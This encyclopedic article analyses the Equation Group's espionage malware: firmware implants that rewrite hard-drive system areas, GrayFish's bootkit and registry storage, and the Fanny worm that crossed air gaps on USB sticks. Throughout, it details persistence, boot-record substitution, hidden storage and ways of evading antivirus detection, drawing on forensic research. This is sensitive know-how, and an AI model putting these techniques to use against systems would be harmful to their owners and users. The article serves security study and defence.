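# Equation Group firmware implants and hard-drive reprogramming

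## Background: the computer inside a disk drive

On 16 February 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab announced that it had uncovered a long-running espionage operation by a group it named the Equation Group. Some of the group's tools could rewrite the firmware of hard drives. Firmware is the software that runs a device itself, separate from the computer's operating system. According to Kaspersky Lab (2015), malware in a drive's firmware could survive formatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system. Security specialists use the term persistence for an intruder's ability to remain on a machine after restarts, wiping or reinstallation. Reinstalling had been the dependable last resort for an infected computer, but it no longer guaranteed a clean machine because the drive could infect the new system.

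Kaspersky sells antivirus software and runs a research team that was then tracking more than 60 hacking groups. It did not say which government, if any, backed the Equation Group. Leaked documents and code later tied the group's tools to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic eavesdropping. Analysts generally identify the group with Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that broke into computers.

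Five dates give the outline:

- 2001: In August someone registered the internet address of an Equation Group command server, a machine from which an attacker directs malware and collects its data. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, adds that other addresses may go back to 1996.
- 2008: The group built Fanny, a worm that travelled on USB sticks, apparently in July. Kaspersky Lab's *Equation Group* (2015), the company's technical report, concludes that its main purpose was to map networks behind an air gap, which is the separation of a computer or network from the internet and from other networks.
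- 2013: The German magazine Der Spiegel published a catalogue of NSA implants. Schneier (2014), in *IRATEMONK*, reprinted the entry for one that sat in hard-drive firmware.
- 2015: Kaspersky published its findings. It counted more than 500 victims, and found the module that rewrote drive firmware aimed at only a few.
- 2016: A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released code that it said it had stolen from the Equation Group.

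### The drive's own processor and software

A hard disk drive stores data as magnetic patterns on spinning platters, and heads on a moving arm read and write them. Steering the arm, correcting errors and exchanging data with the computer require a lot of calculation, so every drive contains its own processor, memory and software. The pseudonymous security writer trulycrisp calls this "a mini computer inside a computer" in *Drive Firmware Security*.

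In *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*, Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues examined one commercial drive in detail. They found an ARM processor, of the same broad family that runs most phones, as well as working memory, a small flash chip and read-only memory. When the power comes on, the processor runs start-up code from the read-only memory, which loads a cut-down firmware from the flash chip. This firmware can do little more than start the hardware and read the platters. It then fetches the main firmware from the system area, the part of the disk that the maker reserves for the drive's own firmware and records. The operating system cannot address this area. The researchers found almost the same design in a second drive from the same product family, and something very similar in a brief look at another big manufacturer's drive.

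Gill (2017), who runs the data-recovery company Gillware, describes the same sequence in *Firmware Corruption and Data Recovery*. Gill adds that the first piece of start-up code comes from the chip supplier, and the drive manufacturer leaves it unchanged. The manufacturer writes all the later code and may revise a single product line's firmware ten or twenty times in a year.

A hard drive keeps most of its software on the platters that the software controls, partly because of size. According to the repair company Rossmann Group, a modern drive's full firmware is orders of magnitude too large for the flash chip. Cost and convenience also seem to have mattered, judging by an older patent on Google Patents, *Method of constructing a hard disk drive having uploadable/downloadable firmware*. Makers used to put the code in a memory chip that nobody could change after it was first written, so fixing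 a serious fault meant replacing the chip. Rewritable flash chips avoided this but cost more. Storing the code on the platters solved both problems, and it left most of the drive's software on a medium designed to be rewritten.

According to Gill, besides code, the system area holds calibration values, tables for finding data, performance logs, the drive's health records and lists of defective sectors (a sector is the smallest patch of disk that the drive can address). Some of these differ between drives from the day of manufacture and keep changing as the disk wears. This makes it harder to check a drive by comparing it with a known good one. *The Impact of Hard Disk Firmware Steganography on Computer Forensics* (Sutherland, Davies and colleagues, 2009) points out that an investigator can compare some of the code against an identical model, but no other drive will have the same defect list.

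### What happens when a program reads a file

The drive presents its storage to the computer as one long row of numbered blocks. The computer requests blocks by number and has no information about the platters and heads.

When a word processor opens a letter, it requests the file by name from the operating system. The operating system looks up which numbered blocks hold the file and, if it has no recent copy in memory, sends the drive a request for those blocks. Specialised hardware inside the drive receives the request and alerts the firmware, which checks the drive's own memory for a recent copy. If there is none, the firmware converts each block number into a physical position, meaning a platter surface, a track and a sector. If the firmware's defect list shows that a sector has failed, the firmware uses a spare sector instead, without reporting the change to the computer. The heads move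 into position, the platter turns beneath them, and the data travels back over the cable to the word processor.

The computer cannot see where the bytes it receives came from. When it requests a block, it cannot check the drive's reply because it has no other way to read the platter. Zaddach and colleagues write that modern workstations and servers "implicitly trust hard disks" to behave as plain storage. Even accidental faults show how completely the computer depends on the drive's replies. Gill describes a 40-gigabyte drive that reported the wrong model name and a capacity of zero once its firmware was corrupt.

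Sutherland and colleagues showed the same thing deliberately. They put a distinctive keyword into a text file on a Fujitsu drive, then edited one of the drive's defect lists to mark the file's location as faulty, without changing any program code. The computer could no longer reach the file, and searches of the drive did not find the keyword. When the researchers restored the list, the file came back. The result matters for forensic work because standard investigation tools copy a disk by requesting every numbered block in turn, so the copy contains only what the firmware returns.

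Checking the firmware itself runs into the same difficulty. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, explained in the comments on Securelist that there is a standard way to write firmware to a drive but none to read it back. The company's announcement went further, quoting him as calling it "impossible" to scan an infected drive's firmware. That is too strong as a general statement, because data-recovery laboratories routinely read system areas, and Gillware tries to back up the firmware of every drive it receives. But this work requires specialised tools and knowledge of each model. Kaspersky argued more convincingly on its company blog that firmware checks rely on the very firmware being checked.

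### Solid-state drives

Solid-state drives store data in flash memory chips instead of on platters. Their firmware keeps a table that maps each block number to a location in the flash, and updates it as the computer writes and erases data. The drive also stores its own code and records in these chips, and according to trulycrisp, they don't have to be in a fixed location.

The arrangement is otherwise familiar. In *Boot ROM and Security for Enterprise SSDs*, Konan, an engineer at the memory manufacturer SK Hynix, describes a start-up that runs from read-only memory to a small loader, then to the main firmware. The computer still requests numbered blocks and accepts whatever the drive returns. *CertiFlash* (2026), a study of solid-state drive firmware, cites a different approach called D-Shield, which moves encryption and integrity checking to the computer's processor so that the computer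 no longer has to trust the drive's firmware.

### Why the first code to run has the advantage

A computer also starts in stages. The first software to run is the firmware on its main circuit board, called the BIOS on older machines and UEFI on newer ones. A disk-drive patent on Google Patents describes the traditional order, in which the BIOS reads a small program called the boot record from a standard place on the disk and copies it into memory. The processor then runs the boot record, which loads the core of the operating system. Antivirus software and other security tools generally start after that.

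Each startup stage loads the next one into memory before handing over control, so it can change what it loads, for instance by removing a security check or adding its own code. The later software may have no independent way to detect the change. GrayFish, one of the Equation Group's tools, worked this way. It included a bootkit, which is malware that runs before the operating system and alters it as it loads. Kaspersky Lab found that GrayFish controlled the launch of Windows at every stage.

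The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a bug in EDK II, the open-source code from which most manufacturers build their UEFI firmware. An attacker who could reach a machine during a network boot could run code before the operating system loaded. In the laboratory, Google's researchers used the bug to alter the firmware's signature checks. The machine then started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which is supposed to block such systems, was still on.

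*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for AI laboratories, applies the same reasoning to AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. An attacker who can modify an accelerator's firmware can disable the protections that the firmware implements, including attestation, a device's cryptographic proof of which firmware it is running.

A disk drive has its own processor, which goes through its own start-up, and the computer can load an operating system from the drive only after the drive reports that it is ready. The drive's firmware is therefore already running when the computer requests the boot record, and it supplies the response. Kaspersky Lab warned that altered firmware could return a malicious block at this point. This attack, boot-record substitution, gives the computer the attacker's start-up code instead of the genuine boot record. Checks on the main circuit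 board's firmware do not examine the software inside the drive. TechTarget, summarising guidance from the US standards agency NIST, notes that a disk controller and the computer it serves may each need a separate chain of trust, a series of checks in which each piece of software verifies the next before running it.

### How genuine updates reach a drive

Manufacturers fix faults in drives that customers already own, so every drive needs a way to accept new firmware. The owner normally runs the maker's update program, which sends the new firmware over the same connection that carries ordinary data, so nobody has to open the case. On the drive that Zaddach and colleagues studied, malware could use the maker's own tool to install altered firmware if it had administrator rights, the level of control needed to install software for the whole machine.

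Manufacturers usually protect firmware with a digital signature. They sign each file with a secret key, and the drive refuses files whose signature does not match. Zaddach and colleagues found signed firmware on some storage controllers and USB sticks but considered these exceptions. The practice has since spread, and trulycrisp describes encrypted firmware as the general rule on modern drives and signed firmware as common. Konan writes that once a solid-state drive has left the factory, sending a signed file from the host computer should be the only way to load new firmware. Sandisk's *Protect Your Drive* makes a similar claim about Western Digital's enterprise drives, which also verify their firmware at every start. The last two sources are manufacturers' accounts of how their products should work, and neither reports an attempt to break the protections.

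### What an ordinary clean-up reaches

In incident response, a team typically detects an intrusion, disconnects the affected machines from the network, wipes and rebuilds them, and returns them to service. An ordinary wipe fills the drive's numbered blocks with new data, and a reinstallation writes a new operating system into them, but neither replaces the firmware in the system area. Sutherland and colleagues noted that a wipe can also miss old user data, because the sectors on the drive's defect lists are hidden from the operating system.

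## Recovered malware: how infections began and how they crossed air gaps

Kaspersky Lab's researchers found the Equation Group while studying Regin, a spying platform they attributed to a state, on a computer in the Middle East. Four other espionage groups had also infected the computer, which the researchers nicknamed the "Magnet of Threats". According to Kaspersky Lab, one module on it matched neither Regin nor the other four groups' tools. The module belonged to EquationDrug, one of the Equation Group's main spying platforms.

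The researchers then searched for related malware by comparing code statistically and by tracing what else used the same command servers. They found the Fanny worm, a small program called DoubleFantasy that checks whether a victim is worth spying on, and EquationLaser, an implant from the early 2000s. Later work added GrayFish and TripleFantasy. This method finds tools that share code or servers with known tools, so it could have missed anything the group built separately.

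Kaspersky had the Fanny worm in its collection for years before linking it to the Equation Group. The company's automatic systems blocked Fanny in December 2008, but security software at one time classified it as a variant of Zlob, a large family of ordinary criminal malware. Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* recalls that few people paid attention in 2010 when a supposed Zlob sample was found to have used one of the Stuxnet worm's techniques before Stuxnet did. In 2014, Kaspersky's researchers wrote a detection rule for the Equation Group's library of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws in other software), and the rule matched Fanny.

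The wrong label may have been deliberate. Part of Fanny imitates the way common criminal malware installs itself, and the researchers think its developers wanted automated systems to classify it as common malware and delete it without investigating further. If so, this worked for about six years. Many organisations close an incident once their antivirus has named and removed a file, and with Fanny they would have closed it too early.

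### How the malware arrived

DoubleFantasy mostly arrived through the web. Kaspersky Lab obtained a script that the attackers had planted in a hacked discussion forum, one of several Islamist forums they used. The script ignored visitors who had not logged in and those using certain internet providers in Jordan, Turkey and Egypt. It sent everyone else's username to a separate server that could attack selected users. Other attacks came through advertisements on popular Middle Eastern websites.

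Kaspersky counted seven exploits in the group's malware. At least four were zero-days when the group used them, meaning that no fix yet existed for the flaws they targeted. The group took one of the seven from a rival, the hackers behind the 2009 Aurora attacks, and reused it against government users in Afghanistan. Kaspersky saw the malware try at most three exploits on a machine, one after another. If all three failed, it left the machine uninfected.

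Much of the evidence about web attacks comes from failed attempts. In March 2013 Kaspersky's software blocked an attack on a customer who was browsing a forum, but the researchers never recovered the exploit, which targeted the version of Firefox inside the Tor anonymity browser. They also studied a later server that attacked several customers without success. When the researchers tried to download the next stage of the malware, the address no longer worked. The early steps of these attacks are therefore better documented than the successful infections that followed elsewhere.

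The best-documented delivery used a CD. In 2009 scientists from several countries attended a conference in Houston, and some later received a disc of conference photographs by post. When a recipient inserted the disc, a program on it tried three Windows exploits in turn to gain administrator rights. It then displayed the photographs and, on suitable machines, installed DoubleFantasy. Kaspersky Lab found that two of the three exploits were zero-days at the time.

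According to the file timestamps, the developers built DoubleFantasy and its installer in March 2009 and the disc's launch program in December. This suggests that the group put a standard implant on a specially made disc. The launch program would not install DoubleFantasy on a machine running certain products from two other antivirus companies, or on any machine after 1 July 2010. After that date, a user would see only the disc's photographs.

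Kaspersky calls this delivery method interdiction, which means intercepting goods in transit and replacing them with altered copies. The evidence for interception is indirect. The disc carried very rare malware, and the researchers did not believe the organisers had put it there on purpose, but they could not establish where or how anyone had tampered with the disc. They also found an Oracle installation CD that carried EquationLaser. Dark Reading (2015) reported that the Houston disc contained Fanny, but Kaspersky's analysis of the files identifies DoubleFantasy.

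### DoubleFantasy checks the target

DoubleFantasy was a small program that let the operators decide whether to install a larger one. It sent back basic information about the computer, including its network addresses, Windows version, registered owner and installed software. It could also run other programs and copy files. If the victim looked interesting, the operators installed EquationDrug or GrayFish and generally removed DoubleFantasy afterwards. If the victim turned out to be, for example, a security researcher, they could remove DoubleFantasy without installing anything else.

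The program generated little network traffic. By default, it contacted its command server about once a week, after checking that well-known websites were reachable. If it could not reach a server for 180 days, it uninstalled itself. A later version also stole passwords and used them to get through the proxy servers that many companies place between their staff and the internet.

These habits make it hard to reconstruct an attack. An investigator who finds GrayFish will probably not find the program that preceded it. If the investigator finds nothing, the machine may be untouched, or the operators may have inspected and abandoned it. Weekly connections may be the only lasting trace, if the organisation keeps its network records long enough.

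### EquationDrug and GrayFish

EquationDrug was in use from about 2003 to 2013. Kaspersky compares its design to a miniature operating system, with a central program that loads separate modules as the operators need them. Some modules recorded keystrokes, intercepted network traffic or watched the victim's web browsing. Others monitored removable drives, and one, the Windows disk module, rewrote drive firmware. EquationDrug kept stolen data in encrypted files disguised as fonts. Kaspersky thinks its countdown timer would have made it delete itself after several months without commands.

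The operators chose modules for each victim, so a single infected machine shows only part of the platform. Kaspersky found modules with 30 different identification numbers. Assuming the developers had numbered them in sequence, it estimated that 86 more existed. However, the published numbers are all even, and the highest leaves room for only 102 modules in total, so 72 would be missing. By either estimate, Kaspersky had found less than a third of the modules.

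Modern versions of Windows would not run EquationDrug's core directly because it had no trusted digital signature. GrayFish, which the group apparently developed between 2008 and 2013, solved this problem and replaced EquationDrug. Its bootkit takes control by altering the boot record. GrayFish then gets its own code into the Windows kernel by loading a genuine, signed driver from a CD-copying program and exploiting a flaw in it. Researchers had known about the flaw since 2009, but the driver's signature was still valid in 2015.

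GrayFish keeps its modules and the data it steals in the Windows registry, the database where Windows and other programs store their settings. It encrypts everything it stores there and decrypts each part only when needed. An antivirus program that scans files will find no malicious programs, because GrayFish does not store any as ordinary files.

GrayFish starts up in four or five stages, each of which decrypts and runs the next. The key to one stage depends on the individual machine. Windows' file system can give a folder a unique identifier, and GrayFish makes the key by running the Windows folder's identifier through a one-way hash function a thousand times. The identifier is different on any other computer, so the stage can't be decrypted there. If any error occurs during launch, the whole platform deletes itself.

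Both features hinder investigators. An investigator who copies only the registry to a laboratory machine cannot decrypt the data, and removing one component from a live machine may cause GrayFish to erase the rest at the next start. Copying the whole disk while the infected system is switched off avoids both problems, as long as the drive returns its true contents.

Costin Raiu of Kaspersky Lab said that GrayFish could capture the password that unlocks an encrypted disk, because it is active from the moment the computer boots. He gave no example of a victim whose password was captured this way.

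GrayFish on its own would not survive a thorough disk wipe, because the boot record and the registry both occupy ordinary numbered blocks. To return after a wipe, the malware needed either another route into the machine or a hiding place outside those blocks. The disk module provided such a hiding place.

### Fanny carries data and commands on USB sticks

The web attacks and DoubleFantasy's weekly reports both require an internet connection. Fanny could work without one, by using USB sticks to carry messages between isolated machines and connected ones. Kaspersky reconstructed the process from the code:

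1. Someone opens an infected stick in Windows Explorer. Because of a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, Fanny runs without anyone clicking on it. This works even where the owner has turned off Autorun, the feature that starts programs from removable media.
2. If the user lacks administrator rights, Fanny exploits a second Windows flaw to gain them. It then installs itself and hides its files from view.
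3. Fanny tries to contact its command server. On a connected machine, it can download more malware. On an isolated machine, it relies on the stick.
4. When someone plugs in a new stick, Fanny sets aside about one megabyte as a hidden storage area. It records the Windows version, the names of the computer, user and company, and a list of running programs.
5. Someone takes the stick to a connected computer that Fanny has also infected. Fanny reads the hidden area there and sends the contents to the operators.
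6. The operators can send commands back in the same way. When the stick returns to the isolated computer, Fanny carries them out. A command might copy a particular file to the stick or install an additional component.

Each copy of Fanny also carried a counter that limited its spread. The counter went down with every successful infection, and when it reached its minimum, Fanny cleaned the USB stick and stopped copying itself. This kept the worm from spreading indefinitely and attracting attention, although it still reached thousands of machines.

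The hidden area was part of the stick's ordinary storage. Fanny marked it with a directory entry that Windows, Mac OS and Linux treat as damaged and ignore. A user would not see the area, but an investigator who copied every block of the stick would also copy the hidden data. Nothing in Kaspersky's description suggests that Fanny altered the stick's firmware.

Fanny relied on people carrying USB sticks, both to get into an isolated network and to communicate with it. The worm had to be running on a computer at each end. A command went in on one trip and its result came out on another, so a single exchange could take days or weeks if staff rarely moved files. Cleaning the connected computer, patching the isolated one or banning the sticks would each have stopped Fanny from working across the air gap.

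Kaspersky inferred Fanny's purpose from what its code could do. It has not established which networks the worm mapped, and it says the true target remains unknown.

### The exploits Fanny shared with Stuxnet

Both of Fanny's Windows exploits were zero-days in 2008, and both later appeared in Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Kaspersky Lab dates their arrival in Stuxnet to June 2009 and March 2010. Fanny's timestamp gives a build date of July 2008. A developer can falsify a timestamp, but a copy of Fanny reached Kaspersky's collection in December 2008, before either exploit appeared in Stuxnet.

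The link between the groups behind Fanny and Stuxnet is less certain than the order of events. Because the two worms used the same pair of exploits at around the same time, Kaspersky Lab concluded that their developers were "either the same or working closely together". The code for gaining administrator rights fits close cooperation better than a single team. Stuxnet's version targeted one release of Windows, while Fanny's was more complex and worked on many, although both shared some unusual coding habits. A common supplier could also explain much of this evidence.

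Kaspersky suggested that the Equation Group might have delivered Stuxnet as well as sharing exploits for it, since some of the worm's earliest victims seem to have had Equation Group malware on their machines. Fanny may also have mapped some of Stuxnet's future targets, but the evidence for this is thin. When Kaspersky measured Fanny's traffic years after Stuxnet, Pakistan, Indonesia and Vietnam accounted for about 90% of it, and Iran was not among the main sources. The pattern in 2008 may have been different.

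### Later malware that crosses air gaps

Attackers have continued to rely on USB drives. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of air-gap malware that researchers had documented over 15 years. All 17 ran on Windows, used USB drives to carry data and were for espionage. About half could only carry data out, so the attackers could not send the malware new instructions after infection. Fanny, which dates from early in that period, was one of the more capable designs because its channel worked in both directions.

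Most of the 17 worked remotely, like Fanny. A compromised computer with an internet connection infected any USB stick that someone plugged into it. A few used no connected computer, and ESET thinks these needed a person on site to bring the stick, start the malware and take the data away.

Researchers have devised many other ways to cross an air gap. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one in which malware already on the computer controls the power to USB ports and can signal through changes in a phone's charging. ESET found no publicly documented attack that used a covert physical signal, and advised defenders to deal with USB drives first.

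The discovery of four new malware sets in 2020 may reflect growing interest in isolated systems, as SecurityWeek concluded, but a tool's discovery date is weak evidence of when attackers built or used it. Several of the sets in ESET's survey had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. Fanny took about six years to identify, even though an antivirus company had a copy.

A group called GoldenJackal has since built two toolsets for isolated networks. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) traces the first to a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. The attackers used the second against a government organisation in a European Union country between 2022 and 2024. The embassy attack closely resembled Fanny's round trip. A USB stick carried information about the isolated computer to a connected one, then returned with programs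 to run. The main difference was that a person first had to click on a malicious program disguised as a folder.

North Korean hackers have adopted a similar method. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One program passes commands and stolen data in both directions through a hidden folder on a USB drive, and can address a command to a particular computer. Another hides the owner's files on the drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, which infect the computer when the owner opens them. Park does not identify an isolated network that the tools reached.

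Fanny's first step relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft later fixed. These newer tools only need someone to open a familiar-looking file or folder, so updating Windows would not be enough to stop them. In ESET's survey, more than three quarters of the older sets used malicious shortcuts or Autorun. Defenders can check for both on any drive that enters an isolated network.

Other groups have hidden storage on the USB drive itself. A reader of *Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware* (Schneier, 2016) quoted a description of malware that used specially prepared USB drives with a file system that Windows could not display. The reader pointed out that the idea was not new, since tools for changing a stick's apparent size were already circulating. Fanny did something similar on whatever ordinary stick a victim used. *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, a catalogue entry from the US non-profit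 MITRE, lists several more groups and tools that copy data onto USB drives, some of them from isolated machines.

Requiring staff to scan USB drives does not always prevent an infection. According to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), Japan's army received eight USB drives during earthquake relief work in March 2024, six of which carried malware. Staff were supposed to scan drives on receipt and during use, yet the infection lasted until February 2025, when a soldier reported a slow computer. More than 50 computers had connected to the infected drives, and nearly half of those computers handled classified data. Newsweek took these details from the newspaper Nikkei, which cited internal army documents.

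### How many machines the group infected

Kaspersky Lab counted 500 or more victims in more than 30 countries, though a summary of its report by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, gives at least 42 countries. Iran, Russia and Pakistan had the most victims, according to Dark Reading. Victims included governments, telecommunications companies, nuclear researchers, banks and firms that developed encryption. Many infections were on servers, often domain controllers, which manage user accounts for a whole network. Equation Group ran the operation through more than 300 internet domains and more than 100 servers.

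The count of 500 combines reports from Kaspersky's customers with data from sinkholes. A sinkhole is a server that researchers run to receive the traffic that infected machines send to an attacker's former address. Because the malware could delete itself, Kaspersky assumed the true total over the years was much higher, probably tens of thousands.

It also estimated that the group infected about 2,000 machines a month. This figure comes from text that the developers left in the malware. Three of the strings contain a codename, a date and time, and what looks like a serial number: 82051410 on 30 July 2008, 82053737 on 3 September and 82055898 on 16 October. If the number rises by one with each infection, the monthly rate is easy to calculate:

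| Period in 2008 | Days | Rise in serial number | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July to 3 September | 34.7 | 2,327 | about 2,040 |
| 3 September to 16 October | 43.2 | 2,161 | about 1,520 |
| Whole period | 77.9 | 4,488 | about 1,750 |

Kaspersky's text gives the last date as 10 October, but the string has 16 October. Using 10 October would raise the average to about 1,900 a month, closer to the published figure. Kaspersky also mentions a fourth event, on 30 September, but its string has no serial number, so it cannot be used in the estimate.

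If the serial number counts infections, the rate was roughly 1,500 to 2,000 a month. But it may count something else, such as copies of the malware that the developers prepared, or tasks in a larger system. It cannot be a simple count of infections from zero, because reaching 82 million at 2,000 a month would have taken more than 3,000 years. Three numbers from eleven weeks in 2008 are also weak evidence of the rate in other years. A steady 2,000 a month from 2001 to early 2015 would come to more than 300,000 infections, well above Kaspersky's estimate of tens of thousands.

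Kaspersky took over the Fanny worm's command address and received connections from more than 11,200 internet addresses in five months, so the count of 500 must leave out most of Fanny's victims. The number of addresses is a poor measure of the number of infected computers, because a home connection may change its address several times in five months and an office full of computers may share one. Kaspersky suggested that there might have been 50,000 infections in 2009, but this was a guess.

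Sinkholes give good evidence that infected machines still exist and of roughly where they are. They cannot detect machines where the malware has already deleted itself, or machines that report to addresses the attackers still control. Kaspersky had taken over only a couple of dozen of the group's 300 or so domains. A Fanny sinkhole also receives nothing from the isolated computers that the worm was apparently built to reach, because they cannot connect to it.

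One sinkhole received connections from many computers in China that identified themselves as Macs, from which Kaspersky inferred that DoubleFantasy had a Mac version. Raiu went further and told Dark Reading that the company knew Mac malware existed, although it had no sample. The inference is reasonable because the connections fit DoubleFantasy's usual pattern, but it is unproven because a program can be made to report any platform.

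Customer data has other gaps. Kaspersky sees more infections in countries where it sells more software, which may affect the ranking of victims. The group also avoided some Kaspersky customers, because the DoubleFantasy installer on the Houston disc quit if it found certain security products, including some of Kaspersky's. ESET points out that computers on isolated networks do not send reports to security companies, which delays the discovery of air-gap malware.

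The recovered files are firmer evidence than any of these counts because other companies can examine them. The Chinese security company Antiy did so in *Analysis of the Equation Group's EQUATION DRUG Platform*, part of a series on the group. Raiu said the group registered new servers in 2014, but Kaspersky found no malware with a build date from that year. Either the newer tools had escaped detection or the developers had begun to falsify the dates. The very low victim count for the disk module is subject to the same gaps in detection.

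## The module that rewrote disk firmware

The disk module is a Windows file called nls_933w.dll. Kaspersky Lab considered it the most advanced of the Equation Group's tools, ahead of anything the company had seen. It stood out among hundreds of files because it contained the names of hard-drive manufacturers. Vitaly Kamluk, one of the researchers, told the security news site Threatpost that the team needed months to work out what it did because they first had to learn each manufacturer's private commands.

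Kaspersky recovered an installer but not the disk implant, the altered firmware that the installer put into a drive. Kamluk said the implant was the sophisticated part, and admitted that "we don't have the firmware itself". Nobody has publicly documented a sample since. The installer is direct evidence of what the operators could do to a drive from Windows, but what the drive did afterwards is mostly inference.

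### Two versions

Kaspersky Lab found one version of the module with each of the group's two main spying platforms.

| | Version 3.0.1 | Version 4.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | EquationDrug | GrayFish |
| Build date in the file | June 2010 | May 2013 |
| Drive categories | 6 | 12 |
| Makes covered | Maxtor, Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung | The same four, plus Hitachi, IBM, Toshiba, and solid-state drives from Micron, OCZ and others |
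| Sample open to the public | Yes | No |

The module assigns each drive to a category based on its model name, its identification number and a few other values that the drive reports. The categories do not correspond one-to-one with brands or models. Two of the six categories in version 3.0.1 cover different generations of Western Digital drives, and two cover Seagate drives. In version 4.2.0, a single category covers drives sold under the Hitachi, IBM and HGST names.

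The Reuters story *Russian researchers expose breakthrough U.S. spying program* (Menn, 2015) reported that the tools could work in drives from more than a dozen companies, or essentially the whole market. This fairly describes the drives the installer could address, but the group may not have had altered firmware ready for all of them. Kaspersky's blog post *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there* (2015) explains that every drive model is different, and that a developer has to fit the malicious code into the existing firmware while keeping all the drive's normal functions working. The module received its altered firmware from outside, so the list of categories doesn't show how many models the group had prepared for.

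The build dates come from file timestamps. The security writer trulycrisp, who took version 3.0.1 apart, thinks its 2010 date is probably genuine because it fits the rest of the file. The module also contains a driver, a small program that runs in the core of Windows. The driver's date of 23 August 2001 is false, because the Microsoft compiler used to build it came out in February 2002. Kaspersky's list of dates on which the group's programmers seem to have been at work includes the same day, so at least one of the list's earliest entries is probably wrong.

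Outside researchers can examine only version 3.0.1. Everything known about the later version, including its support for solid-state drives, comes from Kaspersky.

### A set of single operations

The Chinese security company Antiy began its own analysis two days after Kaspersky's announcement. Antiy's *A Trojan That Modifies Hard Drive Firmware* (2015) reports that the team had no background in drive firmware and progressed very slowly. They found that the module unpacks its driver, which identifies the computer's type of disk controller and sends commands to it. Using a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step, they saw the module request a drive's identification details. They left most of the other commands for later study. Antiy therefore confirmed that the module communicates directly with the drive, but did not observe it rewriting firmware.

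trulycrisp, who wrote the fullest public analysis, tested version 3.0.1 on a Western Digital laptop drive made in April 2010, two months before the module's build date. This version offers twenty separate operations and performs one at a time, on request, rather than infecting a drive automatically once started. The operator selects a drive by its serial number, then chooses what to do with it. Some operations list the drives in the computer, or install and remove the driver. Others copy the drive's firmware, write new contents into the system area, or manage hidden storage there.

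According to trulycrisp, much of the logic for an infection must have been on the command server's side. An investigator who recovers the module has the operators' tools but no record of how they used them. The design also implies a series of exchanges between the victim's computer and the server, which network monitoring might pick up. This design fits Antiy's judgement that the group rewrote firmware only after the malware had reported back and somebody had decided the target was valuable.

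One operation copies a drive's firmware to a file or returns it directly. On the test drive, the module read the flash chip and then looked for 29 parts of the system area. It found and read 24. Most were pieces of firmware, while others held health records and noise settings. The operators may have used this to collect a victim's firmware so that specialists could adapt it and send back an altered version. The sample does not show what the operators did with the copies, but an exact copy of the firmware would help with the painstaking work that Kaspersky's blog describes.

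A matching operation writes the contents of a prepared file into the system area. On the tested type of Western Digital drive, it rejects any file containing an image of the flash chip. These drives keep many sections of their firmware in the system area, so trulycrisp thinks the operators installed the disk implant this way. The operation can also remove a piece of firmware from the drive's internal index, but the data stays on the platter, where a laboratory might later find it. trulycrisp reports results only from reading the drive and bases the account of writing on the code.

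Because the module writes to the system area, its changes survive formatting and a reinstallation of Windows, whatever the implant does.

### Hidden storage

The module's second main function was to store data in the system area. According to trulycrisp, version 3.0.1 can join several separate patches of the system area into one store and index the contents. It divides the store into numbered allocations, each with its own purpose. The scheme is the same for every type of drive, but the commands for reaching the platters differ by manufacturer.

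Only two of these allocations were meant for anything large. The module measures them in 512-byte sectors and allows at most 65,535 sectors in each, which limits each allocation to 33,553,920 bytes, or about 33.5 megabytes. This is a software limit, and a drive with less room in its system area would hold less.

One of the two was probably covert storage. The module can write data to it and read the data back, but has no code for interpreting the contents, although it has such code for other allocations. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky Lab suggested that GrayFish could keep captured disk-encryption passwords in a hidden area like this.

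An allocation of 33.5 megabytes can hold many passwords, encryption keys and documents, but it is only about a ten-thousandth of the capacity of the 320-gigabyte test drive, so the operators would have had to be selective or empty it regularly. The store cannot send data out by itself, so software on the computer has to retrieve it or somebody has to obtain the drive. Stolen files could survive a wipe and remain there until the operators broke in again.

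Kaspersky assumed that the hidden area was invisible to the operating system and even to special forensic software. That is sound for the operating system but too broad for forensic software, since data-recovery laboratories can read system areas.

The module has to find the store's index before it can use the store. Kaspersky Lab had noticed the module searching data from Western Digital drives for certain instructions, and took this to be part of the rewriting process. According to trulycrisp's correction, the drive already contains the implant by this point, and the module is looking for a marker that the altered firmware leaves in the drive's memory to show where the index is. Factory firmware has no such marker, and the module did not find one on the test drive. So in version 3.0.1, the hidden storage seems to have worked only on a drive that the operators had already infected.

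The search is also the best evidence that the implant existed. For this one type of Western Digital drive, the module has four sets of checks, apparently for different variants of altered firmware. Programmers would have little reason to write these checks unless they had made those variants or were about to.

### What the implant probably did

The other large allocation probably held the false start-up code for boot-record substitution. The evidence is circumstantial, but trulycrisp considers substitution the most likely purpose because the module usually handles this allocation together with a small one for settings, and the operation that probably installs the implant treats this allocation specially. The same technique appears in a leaked NSA catalogue entry, reprinted by Schneier, for a tool called IRATEMONK.

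A boot record fills a single sector, but this allocation could be as large as the covert store. If trulycrisp is right about the allocation's purpose, the drive could have held far more than a replacement boot record, perhaps enough to reinstall the whole GrayFish spying platform after a wipe. But the recovered module only moves data into the allocation, and the samples do not show what the operators put there.

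Antiy described how altered firmware could substitute data inside a drive. The firmware would wait until the computer requested a particular sector, then change the data in the drive's own memory before sending it. Antiy took this explanation from the design of an open research board for solid-state drives, so it shows that the method is plausible but not that the Equation Group used it.

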